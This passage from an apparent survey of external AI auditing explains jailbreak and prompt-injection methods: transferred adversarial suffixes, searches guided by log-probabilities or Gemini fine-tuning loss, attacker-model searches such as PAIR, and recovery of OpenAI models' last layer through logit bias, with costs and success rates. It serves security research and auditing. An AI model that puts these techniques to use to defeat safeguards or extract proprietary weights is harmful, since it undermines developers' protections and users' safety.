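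*LoFT* (Shah, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) tested whether attacks transfer better when the surrogate is more similar to the target, by fine-tuning surrogates on the closed models' answers. Attack success rates rose by 39 percentage points on ChatGPT, 7 on GPT-4 and only 0.5 on Claude. A more similar surrogate helps, but a modest amount of fine-tuning does not make up for every difference between two models.

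Filtering may be another reason. Claude's chat website seemed to screen requests before they reached the model, and Zou and colleagues note that the API did not.

The measured success rate also depends on how success is defined. Zou and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if the model made a reasonable effort to comply, and their software looked for stock refusal phrases. Shah and colleagues scored 100 answers in three ways. The original list of phrases gave a success rate of 54%, and a longer list, updated for the way the models now refused, gave 94%. Ten human raters gave an average of 77.8%, lower than the longer list because some answers contained neither a refusal nor anything harmful. Differences between papers that use different judges can therefore be larger than the differences between the models.

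Success on the surrogate doesn't guarantee success on the target either. In one search, Zou and colleagues saw the success rate on closed models rise during the first half and then fall, even though the loss on the open models kept declining. The suffix had apparently overfitted, becoming too specific to the models it was built on. *AnchorRep* (2026), which proposes a defence against transferred attacks, found a similar pattern between requests. Suffixes with a high loss on their original request worked on other requests 71.3% of the time, compared with 46.3% for those with a low loss. The comparison covers only 15 suffixes.

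### Images that worked on one model only

Zou and colleagues' results made it plausible that image attacks could also transfer between models. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, using more than 40 open models that accept images as well as text. They used gradients to find images that made a model comply with harmful requests, and succeeded in fewer than 500 steps on every model they attacked. These images had little or no effect on any other model, even one that shared a vision or language component with the attacked model.

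Images built to attack eight models at once worked on all eight but failed on every model outside the group. Zou and colleagues had used the same strategy with text. Schaeffer and colleagues also treat that text result with some caution, and refer readers to *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2024) as a counterweight.

Images transferred partially, and only between models that were nearly identical. In one test, the models had the same starting weights and differed only in some extra training data. Claude 3 Opus scored their answers for being both harmful and useful. With the image, the attacked model scored about 87.5%, and the scores of its three relatives rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. In another test, an image was built on a model after one pass through its training data and tried on later versions of the same model. After three passes,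 the model scored about 40% with the image and about 30% without an attack. A developer can thus make an auditor's images nearly useless by continuing to train the model, even without trying to fix the weakness.

Schaeffer and colleagues came near the maximum score when they built their attack on eight models closely related to the target. The exception was a closely related target trained in two stages instead of one, against which no attack worked. They do not claim that transfer is impossible, and they concede that they have no mathematical definition of "highly similar". An outside auditor rarely has access to even one model so closely related to the closed model being audited.

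Even a closely related model can fail as a surrogate for text attacks if the developer has defended the target. In *Snare*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) propose defending a model by fine-tuning it so that searches for suffixes run into decoys. They built suffixes on three open models and tried them on fine-tuned copies of the same models. The success rate fell to zero, and the copies still did about as well as the originals on most tests of general ability.

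### What successful suffixes have in common

One explanation for transfer, from research on image models, is that models trained on similar data learn the same features, including some that help predict the right answer but are easy to disturb. An input that disturbs such a feature in one model tends to disturb it in others.

For text, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) looked for measurable causes of transfer inside the models in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. They used Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.2, Llama 2 and Vicuna, all small open models with at most 13 billion weights. For each model, they used GCG to generate 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests, then tried each of the 10,000 suffixes on the other 99 requests, which gave 990,000 results per model.

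Their analysis relies on the refusal direction, which earlier researchers had found in chat models. To calculate it, they average a model's activations over a set of harmful requests and subtract the average over harmless ones:

v = mean(a_harmful) − mean(a_harmless)

Adding v to the activations makes a model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it suppresses refusals. Ball and colleagues found three properties that correlate with successful transfer:

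- The request on its own lies less far along the refusal direction, so the model is less inclined to refuse it.
- The suffix pushes the activations further back along that direction.
- The suffix also moves the activations further at right angles to it.

For example, suppose the activations are two numbers and the refusal direction v is (1, 0). A request's activations are (3, 1) without the suffix and (1, 2) with it. The request starts 3 units along v, and the suffix moves it back 2 units and sideways 1 unit.

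The push mattered most in every model except Vicuna. In Qwen, an increase of one standard deviation in the push multiplied the odds of success by about 21 when the other two properties were at their averages. In Llama 3.2, it multiplied them by about 3. The position of the request mattered most in Vicuna but had no significant effect in Llama 3.2. The sideways movement had the least consistent effect. It was associated with success in all four models when Ball and colleagues analysed it alone, but its effect was negative for Vicuna and Llama 2 in the combined analysis. Similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one made little difference.

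Suffixes built on Llama 3.2, which is harder to break, often worked on Qwen, but suffixes built on Qwen worked on Llama 3.2 so rarely that the analysis found no significant effects. This is a problem for auditors because many of these experiments use Vicuna as the surrogate, and Ball and colleagues list Vicuna as easy to break. A suffix that works on a weak surrogate may not have been tested against defences as strong as the target's.

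They did not study any closed models. All three measures require activations, which an outside auditor can read from the surrogate but not from the target. The findings help explain a transfer between two open models, but an auditor cannot use them to predict whether an attack will work on a closed one.

### Results on newer models

Many recent papers still report results on GPT-3.5 Turbo, where transfer is easiest. The table compares success rates from 2023 with two sets published in 2026. The 2023 rates are for single suffixes, and the versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differ between papers.

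| Paper | Built on | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Google model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 31.7% (PaLM 2) |
| Zou and colleagues | Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 36.1% (PaLM 2) |
| Xu and colleagues | Vicuna | 82% | 8% | 4% (Gemini 2 Flash) |
| Nurlanov and colleagues | Several open models | 82.9% | 22.0% | 51.2% (Gemini 1.5 Pro) |

Xu and colleagues improved on GCG and achieved a 100% success rate when they attacked three open models directly. Their suffix then worked for 82% of requests on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but for at most 8% on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models. They also reran the original GCG, which scored 30% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, close to the 2023 figure, and 0% on GPT-4 Turbo. Part of the fall on GPT-4 may come from stricter judging, since people confirmed each success after two automatic checks.

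*Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) introduces RAILS, which searches on open models by swapping tokens at random and keeping the changes that improve the scores. Because RAILS doesn't add up gradients across models, each open model can use its own tokenizer, and the surrogates can come from different families. On Llama 2, with equal compute, the basic version of this search succeeded on about 42% of requests and GCG on about 45%, a difference within the margin of error. Much of a surrogate's value may therefore come from the unlimited free scores it provides. RAILS's rates in the table look better partly because Nurlanov and colleagues could try up to 20 prompts on each request, while Xu and colleagues had a single suffix.

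GPT-5 is much harder to attack than GPT-4.1. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) found that every earlier method it tested scored 0% on GPT-5, though several had scored above 40% on GPT-4.1. The paper's own method scored 18.67% on GPT-5. In many of the failed attempts, the model had begun to write a harmful answer when a separate filter blocked the output.

Whole conversations can transfer too. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) took 40 conversations that had succeeded on gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and replayed them unchanged on closed models. Its two average measures of success across two Claude models were 16.2% and 6.2%. Among open models, it found that attacks that worked on weaker models did not necessarily work on stronger ones, the same kind of asymmetry that Ball and colleagues found.

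*SALSA* (November 2026) still tests GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. It reports that a rival method's success on GPT-4o depended sharply on which open models supplied its training examples. OpenAI has since moved on to the GPT-6 family, so even the results on GPT-5 are for an earlier generation.

### Successes and failures as evidence

When a transferred input makes the closed model fail, the finding does not depend on the quality of the surrogate, because the auditor has seen the failure on the real system. The success rate is also a lower limit. If transferred suffixes work for 20% of the requests in a test, at least 20% of those requests have some input that defeats the system, and the true share may be much higher.

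A failed transfer is harder to interpret. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, studied AI agents that read emails and other outside material in which an attacker can hide instructions. An attack counted as a success only if the agent carried out the hidden instruction, for example by sending an unauthorised email. Attacks built on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5, but a search that queried GPT-5 directly succeeded in about 5% of attempts. An auditor who relied on transfer alone would have missed this weakness.

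Results on a surrogate can be misleading even when it comes from the same developer as the target. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) tested attacks on the long-term memory of AI assistants, using the cheaper GPT-5-mini as a surrogate for GPT-5. With one type of memory, the attacks succeeded 80% of the time on GPT-5-mini and 70% on GPT-5. With another, they succeeded 85% of the time on GPT-5-mini and never on GPT-5. The paper suggests that the second type needs more precisely formatted attacks and that a full search on GPT-5, which was too expensive to run, would probably find more failures.

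A failed transfer is stronger evidence that a closed model lacks a weakness if the method usually finds weaknesses that exist. Suppose an auditor starts with a 50% probability that the model has a certain weakness. If transferred inputs expose the weakness in 90% of the models that have it, a failed test lowers the probability to about 9%. If they expose it in only 5% of such models, the probability falls only to about 49%.

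Auditors can estimate this percentage by trying their inputs on other open models in which a direct search has already found the weakness. Schaeffer and colleagues in effect did this for image attacks on vision-language models. Every model they attacked directly had the weakness, but transferred images almost never exposed it except between nearly identical models.

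## Searching for failing prompts with probabilities and training losses: GPT-3.5 and Gemini

A transfer attack uses the closed model only at the end, to test a finished input. If the closed model's API returns scores, an auditor can query the model at every step instead. The auditor picks a target output and a starting prompt, tries many small changes to the prompt, scores each version by how probable it makes the target, keeps the best one and repeats. This is called discrete search, because text changes by whole tokens. Zou and colleagues found their suffixes with the same kind of search, except that they used gradients from open models to choose which changes to try.

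Researchers have searched for failing prompts in two commercial models. They scored prompts using the log-probabilities that OpenAI's API returned for GPT-3.5 and the training loss that Google's fine-tuning service reported for Gemini. Both companies have since restricted these scores. Many newer searches use only the text of the answers and rely on a language model to propose better prompts.

### What a score is worth

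Suppose an auditor wants a question about the weather that makes a model begin its answer with "Perhaps". The log-probability of "Perhaps" is −4.6 with one wording and −3.9 with another. These values correspond to probabilities of 1% and 2%, so the auditor can tell from only two queries that the second wording is better.

An auditor who sees only text has to count how often each wording produces "Perhaps". To tell 1% from 2% at the usual 5% significance level, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power), the auditor needs this many answers for each wording:

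n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98) / (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300

That makes 4,600 answers for one comparison, and a search can make thousands of comparisons.

The gap grows with longer targets. If a target has 20 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 10%, given the ones before, the whole string has a probability of 10⁻²⁰, so nobody will ever see it in a sample. Its log-probability is −46.1, and a change to the prompt that doubles the probability of one token raises this to −45.4. A search with scores can detect that small gain and build on it, while an auditor without scores would see no difference between the two prompts, however many answers they collected.

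### Exact strings from GPT-3.5

In *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024) ran a search of this kind on GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a version of GPT-3.5 that continues a text instead of chatting. They tried to make it output each of the 574 harmful strings in a dataset from Zou and colleagues. An attempt succeeded only if the model reproduced the string exactly, which is much harder than getting it to comply with a request in its own words. AutoDAN is effective at the easier task, but when they adapted it to produce exact strings from the open model Vicuna, it succeeded on one of the 574.

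Hayase and colleagues scored each prompt by summing the log-probabilities of the target's tokens. Each score from OpenAI cost money, so in every round they first scored 8,192 modified prompts with the open model Mistral 7B on their own hardware, then sent only the best 32 to OpenAI. They kept the 128 best prompts found so far and always modified the best one.

Mistral 7B would have been a poor surrogate for a pure transfer attack because it was a base model, not trained to refuse harmful requests, so a prompt that worked on it would not have had to overcome refusals. As a filter, it only had to predict roughly which changes would make the target more likely, and the search used GPT-3.5's scores to correct its mistakes. An auditor can therefore screen candidates with a model that is much less similar to the audited one than a model used to build a finished attack would need to be.

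The search cost $80 for all 574 targets, or 14 cents each. It succeeded on 79.6% of targets with a limit of 10 cents per target, and on 86.0% with a limit of 20 cents. The difficulty was mostly with long targets. The prompts had 20 tokens, and the search succeeded on 97.9% of targets no longer than that. Hayase and colleagues then repeated the search on 39 longer targets for which it had failed, using 40-token prompts and up to $2 per target. It succeeded on all 39, at an average cost of 41 cents each.

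The search's success also depended heavily on the starting prompt. For 28% of the target strings, a starting prompt designed to elicit the string worked before the search changed it. When Hayase and colleagues started from random tokens instead, the search succeeded on only 2 of the first 20 targets. Attacks on image classifiers depend much less on where they start. A text search may therefore fail only because of its starting point, so an auditor should try several starting prompts before reporting that a model resisted the attack.

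Hayase and colleagues used open models to compare this with transfer alone. Prompts built entirely on the 13-billion-weight version of Vicuna never produced the exact string from the 7-billion-weight version, and three other pairings of surrogate and target also had a success rate of zero. A search that used the larger Vicuna's gradients but could also query the smaller one for scores succeeded on 38.8% of targets, though it had nearly 400 times as many queries as the search on GPT-3.5. They did not report a transfer-only rate for GPT-3.5, so the zero shows how hard exact strings are to transfer in general.

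They also tested how much the gradient contributes to the search. On the smaller Vicuna, their improved gradient-guided search needed about half as many queries as the original. When they removed the gradient and chose replacement tokens at random, the search still did about 30% better than the original. By that measure, using the gradient reduced the improved search's queries by roughly a third. This reduction is small compared with image classifiers, where an attacker without the weights needs thousands of queries to estimate gradients. The result weakens the case that an auditor needs the weights to search over text, provided that the API returns log-probabilities.

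The scores were stable enough that one query per candidate sufficed. Hayase and colleagues scored the same prompt and target 1,000 times and found a standard deviation of 0.068, while the best and worst prompts on their list usually differed by at least 3. Only about 90% of the finished prompts produced their target again on a second test. They also found that a similar search could defeat two classifiers that screen text for harmful content.

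Until about September 2023, a customer of OpenAI's API could put the target into the prompt and get the log-probabilities of all its tokens in one request. After OpenAI removed this feature, Hayase and colleagues had to combine other settings and score the target one token at a time. By their formula, a 20-token prompt and a 20-token target then used 610 tokens per candidate instead of 40. They saved about 30% of the cost by dropping a candidate as soon as its running total fell below the score of the worst prompt on their list, since each further token could only lower the total. In March 2024 OpenAI blocked this method too, leaving only a slower and much more expensive one.

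### Gemini's training loss as a score

The standard Gemini API did not offer log-probabilities, but Google let customers fine-tune the model and reported the training loss. In *Fun-tuning*, Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025) used that loss to guide a search for failing prompts.

Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the customer's examples, each of which pairs an input with an output. In its simplest form, a training step is

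θ_new = θ − α ∇L(θ)

where θ stands for the weights, L for the loss and α for the learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustment. The service has to compute the loss before it can make the adjustment. With an ordinary learning rate, the model changes from one step to the next, so each loss describes a slightly different model. With a learning rate close to zero, the weights hardly move, and every loss in the job describes the original model. The customer ends up with a model that has learned nothing and a list of scores for text of their choice.

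Labunets and colleagues first checked that such jobs really left the model alone. They submitted the same data with a range of very low learning rates, and the reported losses were identical. They then compared the losses with the average log-probabilities that Vertex AI, Google's platform for businesses, gave for the model's own answers. (This assumes that both services ran the same model.) The results fitted a simple relation for an input x and an output y:

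training loss ≈ K(x) − log p(y | x)

K(x) is an unknown amount that depends on the input. For ten open-ended questions, the correlation between the two measures approached 1 as the answers got longer, because the log-probability term grew with length and K(x) did not.

K(x) also adds noise. A search compares different inputs with the same target, so one candidate may have a lower loss than another only because its K(x) is smaller. This matters most for short targets. Labunets and colleagues tested the effect with three trivia questions, including one about the first president of the United States. They made ten variants of a question by adding a random token to each, picked the variant with the lowest training loss and looked up its rank by log-probability. In 100 repetitions per question, the chosen variant was usually among the best few, though often not the very best. The service also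 shuffled the losses it returned, which added more noise because Labunets and colleagues could restore the order only approximately, with 7% to 8% of the positions wrong.

The main experiment used 40 examples from PurpleLlama, a set of security tests published by Meta. Each example was a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in material that the user asks the model to work on, such as a web page or a piece of code. The search added 20 tokens before and 20 after each human-written instruction. It ran for 45 rounds with two fine-tuning jobs per round, one to choose which token to replace and one to choose the replacement. Each job scored 1,000 candidates, so an example took 90 jobs and 90,000 scores. GPT-4o judged the answers, and an attempt counted as a failure if the model followed the hidden instruction but warned the user.

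| | Gemini 1.0 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction, no search | 42.5% | 27.5% |
| Search with random numbers as scores | 61.3% | 43.8% |
| Search with training losses as scores | 82.0% | 65.3% |
| Time per example with training losses | 16 hours | 60 hours |

All the attacks together cost less than $10, because fine-tuning Gemini was free at the time and Labunets and colleagues paid only to test the prompts. The main limit was time. A fine-tuning job took about 10 minutes on Gemini 1.0 Pro and 40 minutes on Gemini 1.5 Flash, so an auditor who ran the searches one after another would finish about ten examples in a week on 1.0 Pro and fewer than three on 1.5 Flash.

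### What random numbers could do

The middle row of the table comes from an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method to see how much that part contributes. Labunets and colleagues replaced the training losses with random numbers and kept everything else the same. On both models, the success rate was about 21 percentage points higher with the real losses than with random numbers, so the losses helped guide the search.

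But the random numbers alone produced nearly half of the improvement over the original instructions. The explanation is probably that both versions tested the current prompt on the real model after each round and kept the best one. Even without any guidance, the search tried 45 strings per example, and some of them worked. (Taking the best of 45 noisy results also inflates the success rate somewhat, but it does so for both versions.)

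The unguided search took 15 minutes per example, so an auditor could cover all 40 examples in 10 hours. The auditor could expect about 25 successful attacks on Gemini 1.0 Pro, 17 of which would have worked without any search. A week of guided search would yield about eight successful attacks. An auditor with a deadline should therefore try random strings first and use the training losses only on examples where those strings fail.

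Guiding the search with real losses also made almost no difference when the strings were tested on a newer model. Strings built on Gemini 1.5 Flash with the real losses succeeded on 89.0% of examples when used against Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared with 85.5% for strings built with random numbers in place of the losses, a difference within the margin of error. Labunets and colleagues suggest that the newer model may be better at following instructions, including hidden ones.

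Google's own tests had found fewer failures. According to Labunets and colleagues, Google's report on Gemini 1.5 described a search that had internal access, used 15 million queries and succeeded in 0% to 9% of cases. Both results can be correct, because Google was looking for strings that would work across many cases, while Labunets and colleagues built a new string for each example. A low failure rate in a developer's tests may apply only to the kind of attack the developer tried.

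Labunets and colleagues reported the problem to Google in November 2024. In early April 2025, Google set a minimum learning rate and required batches of at least four examples, so that customers could no longer match a reported loss to an individual input. OpenAI had begun enforcing its own minimum learning rate around January 2025, for reasons the researchers did not know. They point out that such limits also hurt ordinary customers, who sometimes need a low learning rate for stable training. Outside auditors also lost access to a score they had been able to get without asking Google for special access.

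### Search by language models

An auditor without scores can't tell whether a small change brought the target any closer to complying, so each attempt has to be a much better guess. In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) use a language model to make these guesses. Their method, PAIR, has an open model, Mixtral, write a prompt and sends it to the target. A third model judges whether the answer is harmful. If it isn't, PAIR gives Mixtral the answer and the verdict, and Mixtral writes another prompt. PAIR ran 30 such conversations for each harmful request, with up to three attempts in each, so it used at most 90 queries per request.

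On a set of 100 requests, PAIR succeeded on 51% with GPT-3.5, 48% with GPT-4 and 73% with Gemini Pro, but on only 3% with Claude Instant 1.2 and none with Claude 2.1. Successful searches on GPT-4 took 23.7 queries on average, while failed searches used all 90 allowed. Counting both kinds of search, an auditor needs about 121 queries per success on GPT-4 and about 2,900 on Claude Instant.

PAIR still needs far fewer queries than searching token by token. On Vicuna, it succeeded on 88% of requests with an average of 10 queries per success, while the gradient-guided search of Zou and colleagues succeeded on 56% with about 256,000. Mixtral can already write natural-sounding prompts, so PAIR doesn't use up queries on gibberish.

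It is less clear how much such a search learns from the answers. Chao and colleagues found most of their successes at the first or second attempt in a conversation. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied a related method, in which a language model criticises the current prompt and then revises it. Some researchers call this criticism a "textual gradient". If it worked like a gradient, false information about the errors should lead to worse prompts. Melcer and colleagues gave the model wrong answer keys for science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic, and found no significant loss of accuracy. They think the criticism mostly improves general features, such as the format of the answers. However, their experiments could detect only large effects, and were designed to raise accuracy rather than to break a model.

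Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe a test at OpenAI in which an attacking model had a fixed number of queries to a GPT-5-series model. The attacker succeeded more often when it could see the results of its earlier attempts than when it made each attempt independently, and the advantage grew with the number of queries. But these results could include token log-probabilities and feedback from judging models as well as the text, so the experiment doesn't show how much the text alone would have helped.

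### Text-only results on newer models

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests, using only text from the API. The strongest method was a tree search, which develops several prompts at once, scores the answers and drops the weaker branches. Franco also tried a single persuasive rewording of each request, with no feedback, and fixed disguises such as encodings.

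| Method | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |

More than half of the tree search's successes on each Fable model came in its first step, which agrees with what Chao and colleagues saw three years earlier. On Fable 5.1, a single rewording did nearly as well as the whole search. Franco switched to a newer attacking model for the Fable 5.1 tests, so part of Fable 5.1's higher failure rate may come from a better attacker.

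Fable 5's rates are low partly because it returned an empty response, which can't be harmful, to 44% of the attempts in the first two rows. Among the attempts it answered, the tree search succeeded on 9.7%, almost the same as the 10.1% for Opus 4.8. The single rewording still worked much less often on Fable 5 (0.7%) than on Opus 4.8 (3.1%).

Franco counted a success only if at least four of five judging models agreed. In tests of PAIR on Opus 4.8, this panel confirmed 15.5% of the successes that the search's own scorer reported. If that scorer had been the only judge, the published success rate would have been more than six times higher. Franco also planned to run PAIR on Fable 5.1 but gave up because of the cost.

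Models that rarely fail on average can still fail often in a particular situation. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) set Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against each other as attackers and defenders, and the attackers won 11.4% of the contests. In a follow-up on protecting a secret, Opus failed in 30 of 60 contests and Gemini in 3. In another, on resisting a false claim of authority, Gemini failed in 26 of 60 and Opus in none. An auditor who ran only one of these follow-ups would have been wrong about which of the two models did better in the other.

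Models from the same developer can differ just as much. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) used an automated attacker to search for prompt injections. On one of the paper's two benchmarks, the attacker succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 28.6% of cases with one attempt and 42.9% with ten. Against Claude Opus 4.5, it succeeded in 4.8% of cases with ten attempts.

*Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) generates prompts without using the target's answers. It uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in any part of a text instead of only continuing it. Given a harmful answer, the model fills in prompts that might have led to it. With 100 such prompts per behaviour, at least one worked on GPT-5 for 53% of 100 harmful behaviours. Random changes to the characters of a request worked for 13%, and suffixes built on an open model worked for 4%.

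These figures depend heavily on the number of attempts. If each prompt has a probability α of working, the chance that at least one of N independent prompts works is

1 − (1 − α)ᴺ

For α = 1%, this is 10% with ten prompts and 63% with a hundred. The same formula applies to the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly marked 1% of answers as harmful, a hundred answers per behaviour would lead to a reported failure for 63% of the behaviours, even if the model had never failed. The older methods had the same number of attempts, and their low rates suggest that the judge's error rate on ordinary refusals was much lower than 1%. The judge may still make more mistakes on the unusual answers that the diffusion model's prompts produce.

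If a prompt causes a failure 1% of the time, an auditor who samples five answers will miss the failure in 95% of tests, and would need about 300 answers for a 95% chance of seeing it. Few auditors have the budget to do this for every prompt. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) proposes collecting a few answers to each prompt first, then using those results and the prompts themselves to predict which prompts that haven't failed yet are most likely to fail later. Spending the remaining budget on those prompts uncovered more hidden failures on the safety benchmark AIR-Bench.

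The strongest automated attacker may be one that outsiders cannot build. OpenAI trained GPT-Red to find prompt injections, using about as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red succeeded in less than 4% of attempts on GPT-5.6 in scenarios from a 2025 competition. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, so the result is weaker evidence of how well it resists attackers that work differently, although it also withstood all the attacks that people had written for the competition. GPT-Red often had access to log-probabilities while it searched, which an outside auditor can't get from OpenAI's strongest models.

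## Recovering the last layer of OpenAI's models from their API

The log-probabilities that guided the search on GPT-3.5 also contain information about how the model is built. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used log-probabilities to measure the width of five OpenAI models, a detail the company had kept secret. OpenAI confirmed all five widths were exactly right. For two of the models, the researchers also recovered the last layer of weights, apart from an ambiguity that no number of queries can resolve.

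Carlini and colleagues planned a large set of queries and calculated the width from all the answers together, because no single answer from the API contains it. This approach is called structured probing.

### How logits reveal the width

At each step, a language model condenses its input into a list of h numbers, called the hidden state. Its last layer then turns the hidden state into one logit for every token in the vocabulary. The number h is the model's width. If g is the hidden state and z the list of logits, the last layer is a matrix W with one row per token and h columns:

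z = W g

The model's vocabulary is much larger than its width. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, while the open LLaMA models have widths between 4,096 and 8,192. The model therefore calculates a long list of logits from a much shorter list of numbers, which leaves a pattern in the logits.

For example, suppose a model has four tokens and a width of two, and the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1). A hidden state (a, b) then produces the logits (a, b, a + b, a − b).

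| Prompt | Hidden state (secret) | Logits |
|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 2) | (1, 2, 3, −1) |
| Second | (2, 1) | (2, 1, 3, 1) |
| Third | (0, 3) | (0, 3, 3, −3) |

An auditor who sees only the logits can work out that the third list equals twice the first minus the second. Every further list will also be a combination of the first two, because they all lie in a two-dimensional plane inside a four-dimensional space. The rank is the largest number of lists that can be chosen so that none is a combination of the others. Here the rank is two, which is the width of the model.

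The same reasoning works for a real model. The rank of the collected lists can't exceed h, and it reaches h once the prompts have produced h linearly independent hidden states. Logits for slightly more than h tokens are enough, so the auditor doesn't need them for the whole vocabulary. With a width of 2,048 and a vocabulary of 100,000, this cuts the work per prompt almost 50-fold.

Log-probabilities give the logits only up to an unknown constant, which differs from prompt to prompt. In the example, these constants would usually raise the rank to three. Subtracting each list's average removes its constant and brings the rank back to at most h.

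### Rounding errors and unused directions

Computers round the numbers they store, so in practice the third list would not be exactly twice the first minus the second, and a strict count of the rank would keep growing with every new prompt. Carlini and colleagues therefore use the singular value decomposition, a standard calculation that finds perpendicular directions in the data and gives each a singular value, which measures how far the lists extend in that direction.

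The three lists in the example have singular values of 6.8, 3.2 and 0. If every logit were off by up to 0.01, the third value could rise to at most 0.035, about 90 times smaller than the second. The method finds the largest drop, measured as a ratio, between one singular value and the next, and takes the number of values before that drop as the width.

For five of six open models, the estimated width was within one of the true width. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768 but was estimated at 757. When Carlini and colleagues inspected its hidden states for 10,000 queries, they found only 757 different directions at the model's normal precision. The others appeared at higher precision, but with very small singular values. The method therefore measures how many directions a model effectively uses, which may be fewer than its full width.

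*The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) reproduced this effect on a small artificial model and also tested random noise. The method found the correct width of 64 even when the noise was as large as the logits, but the error in the recovered last layer grew in proportion to the noise.

### The part of the layer that stays unknown

The singular value decomposition also gives the numbers in the last layer, but in an unknown coordinate system. Suppose someone doubles the first column of W in the example and halves the first number in every hidden state. The first prompt's hidden state changes from (1, 2) to (0.5, 2), but its logits are still (1, 2, 3, −1). More generally, for any invertible h × h matrix S,

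W g = (W S)(S⁻¹ g)

The auditor recovers W S without knowing S. For a model with width 2,048, S contains about 4.2 million unknown numbers. Carlini and colleagues proved that queries alone cannot fully determine W in any common architecture. Most models scale the hidden state to a fixed length before the last layer, which in theory narrows S to a rotation, but the researchers had no efficient algorithm for using this constraint.

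The method also stops at the last layer, because the calculations below it are not linear. In Khilar's example of a small artificial model, 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one matrix below the last layer could change without affecting any output. Better algorithms could not recover those weights from the outputs, because the outputs don't depend on them.

The recovered layer contains a small part of the model's weights. For a LLaMA model with 7 billion weights, it would be 32,000 × 4,096 numbers, or about 2% of the total.

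### Reading logits outside the top five

OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, while the calculation needs them for thousands of tokens that rank much lower. But customers could add a bias to the logits of up to 300 tokens, and the API applied it before calculating the log-probabilities, so a large enough bias moved any chosen token into the top five.

Let R be the most likely token, i the token of interest, B the bias on i, and y the log-probabilities that the API returns. The difference between two log-probabilities again equals the difference between the two logits, one of which now includes the bias:

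yᵢ − y_R = (zᵢ + B) − z_R

zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B

In OpenAI's greeting example, "Hello" had a probability of about 73%. Suppose an auditor adds a bias of 15 to the logit of a very unlikely token and gets back log probabilities of −0.066 for that token and −3.066 for "Hello". With the bias, the token's logit is 3 higher than that of "Hello", so without it the logit is 15 − 3 = 12 lower. The token's probability without the bias is therefore about one in 220,000, which the auditor could hardly have measured by sampling answers.

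One request covered four tokens plus the reference token. At that rate, a full list of 100,000 logits takes about 25,000 requests.

### Results on five OpenAI models

The researchers tested only models that OpenAI had given them permission to test. To keep the weights of the last three models secure, they did not extract the full layer from them and instead estimated the cost of doing so.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the full layer |
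|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, November 2023 chat version | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

Recovering the two full layers cost less than $20 in total. The paper's summary gives a cost of under $2,000 for the full layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo, but that figure is for the Instruct version. The estimate for the chat version is four times higher.

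OpenAI asked the researchers not to publish the widths of the GPT-3.5 models, and they deleted the data from the attack. Readers therefore cannot check the most precise result on a widely used model.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently discovered the same weakness and published an estimate of GPT-3.5 Turbo's width. They collected nearly 6,000 lists of log-probabilities in February 2024 and found the drop in singular values between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because widths are usually powers of two and corrupted answers can only increase the apparent width. They report no confirmation from OpenAI.

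An auditor working without the company's help would be in the same position, and their measurement of the model's width could be more than 500 too high. Inferring a model's size from its width is even less reliable. Finlayson and colleagues inferred that GPT-3.5 Turbo had about 7 billion active parameters, since most known models with a width of 4,096 are about that large. They add that the total could be much higher if the model used only some of its weights for each token.

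### Recognising a model by its outputs

The logits of two different models almost never lie in the same subspace, so an auditor can use the subspace as a signature. Finlayson and colleagues tested this on Pythia-70M, an open model whose developers published copies saved at many points during training. An output from one copy fitted only that copy's subspace, not those of the copies saved just before and after it.

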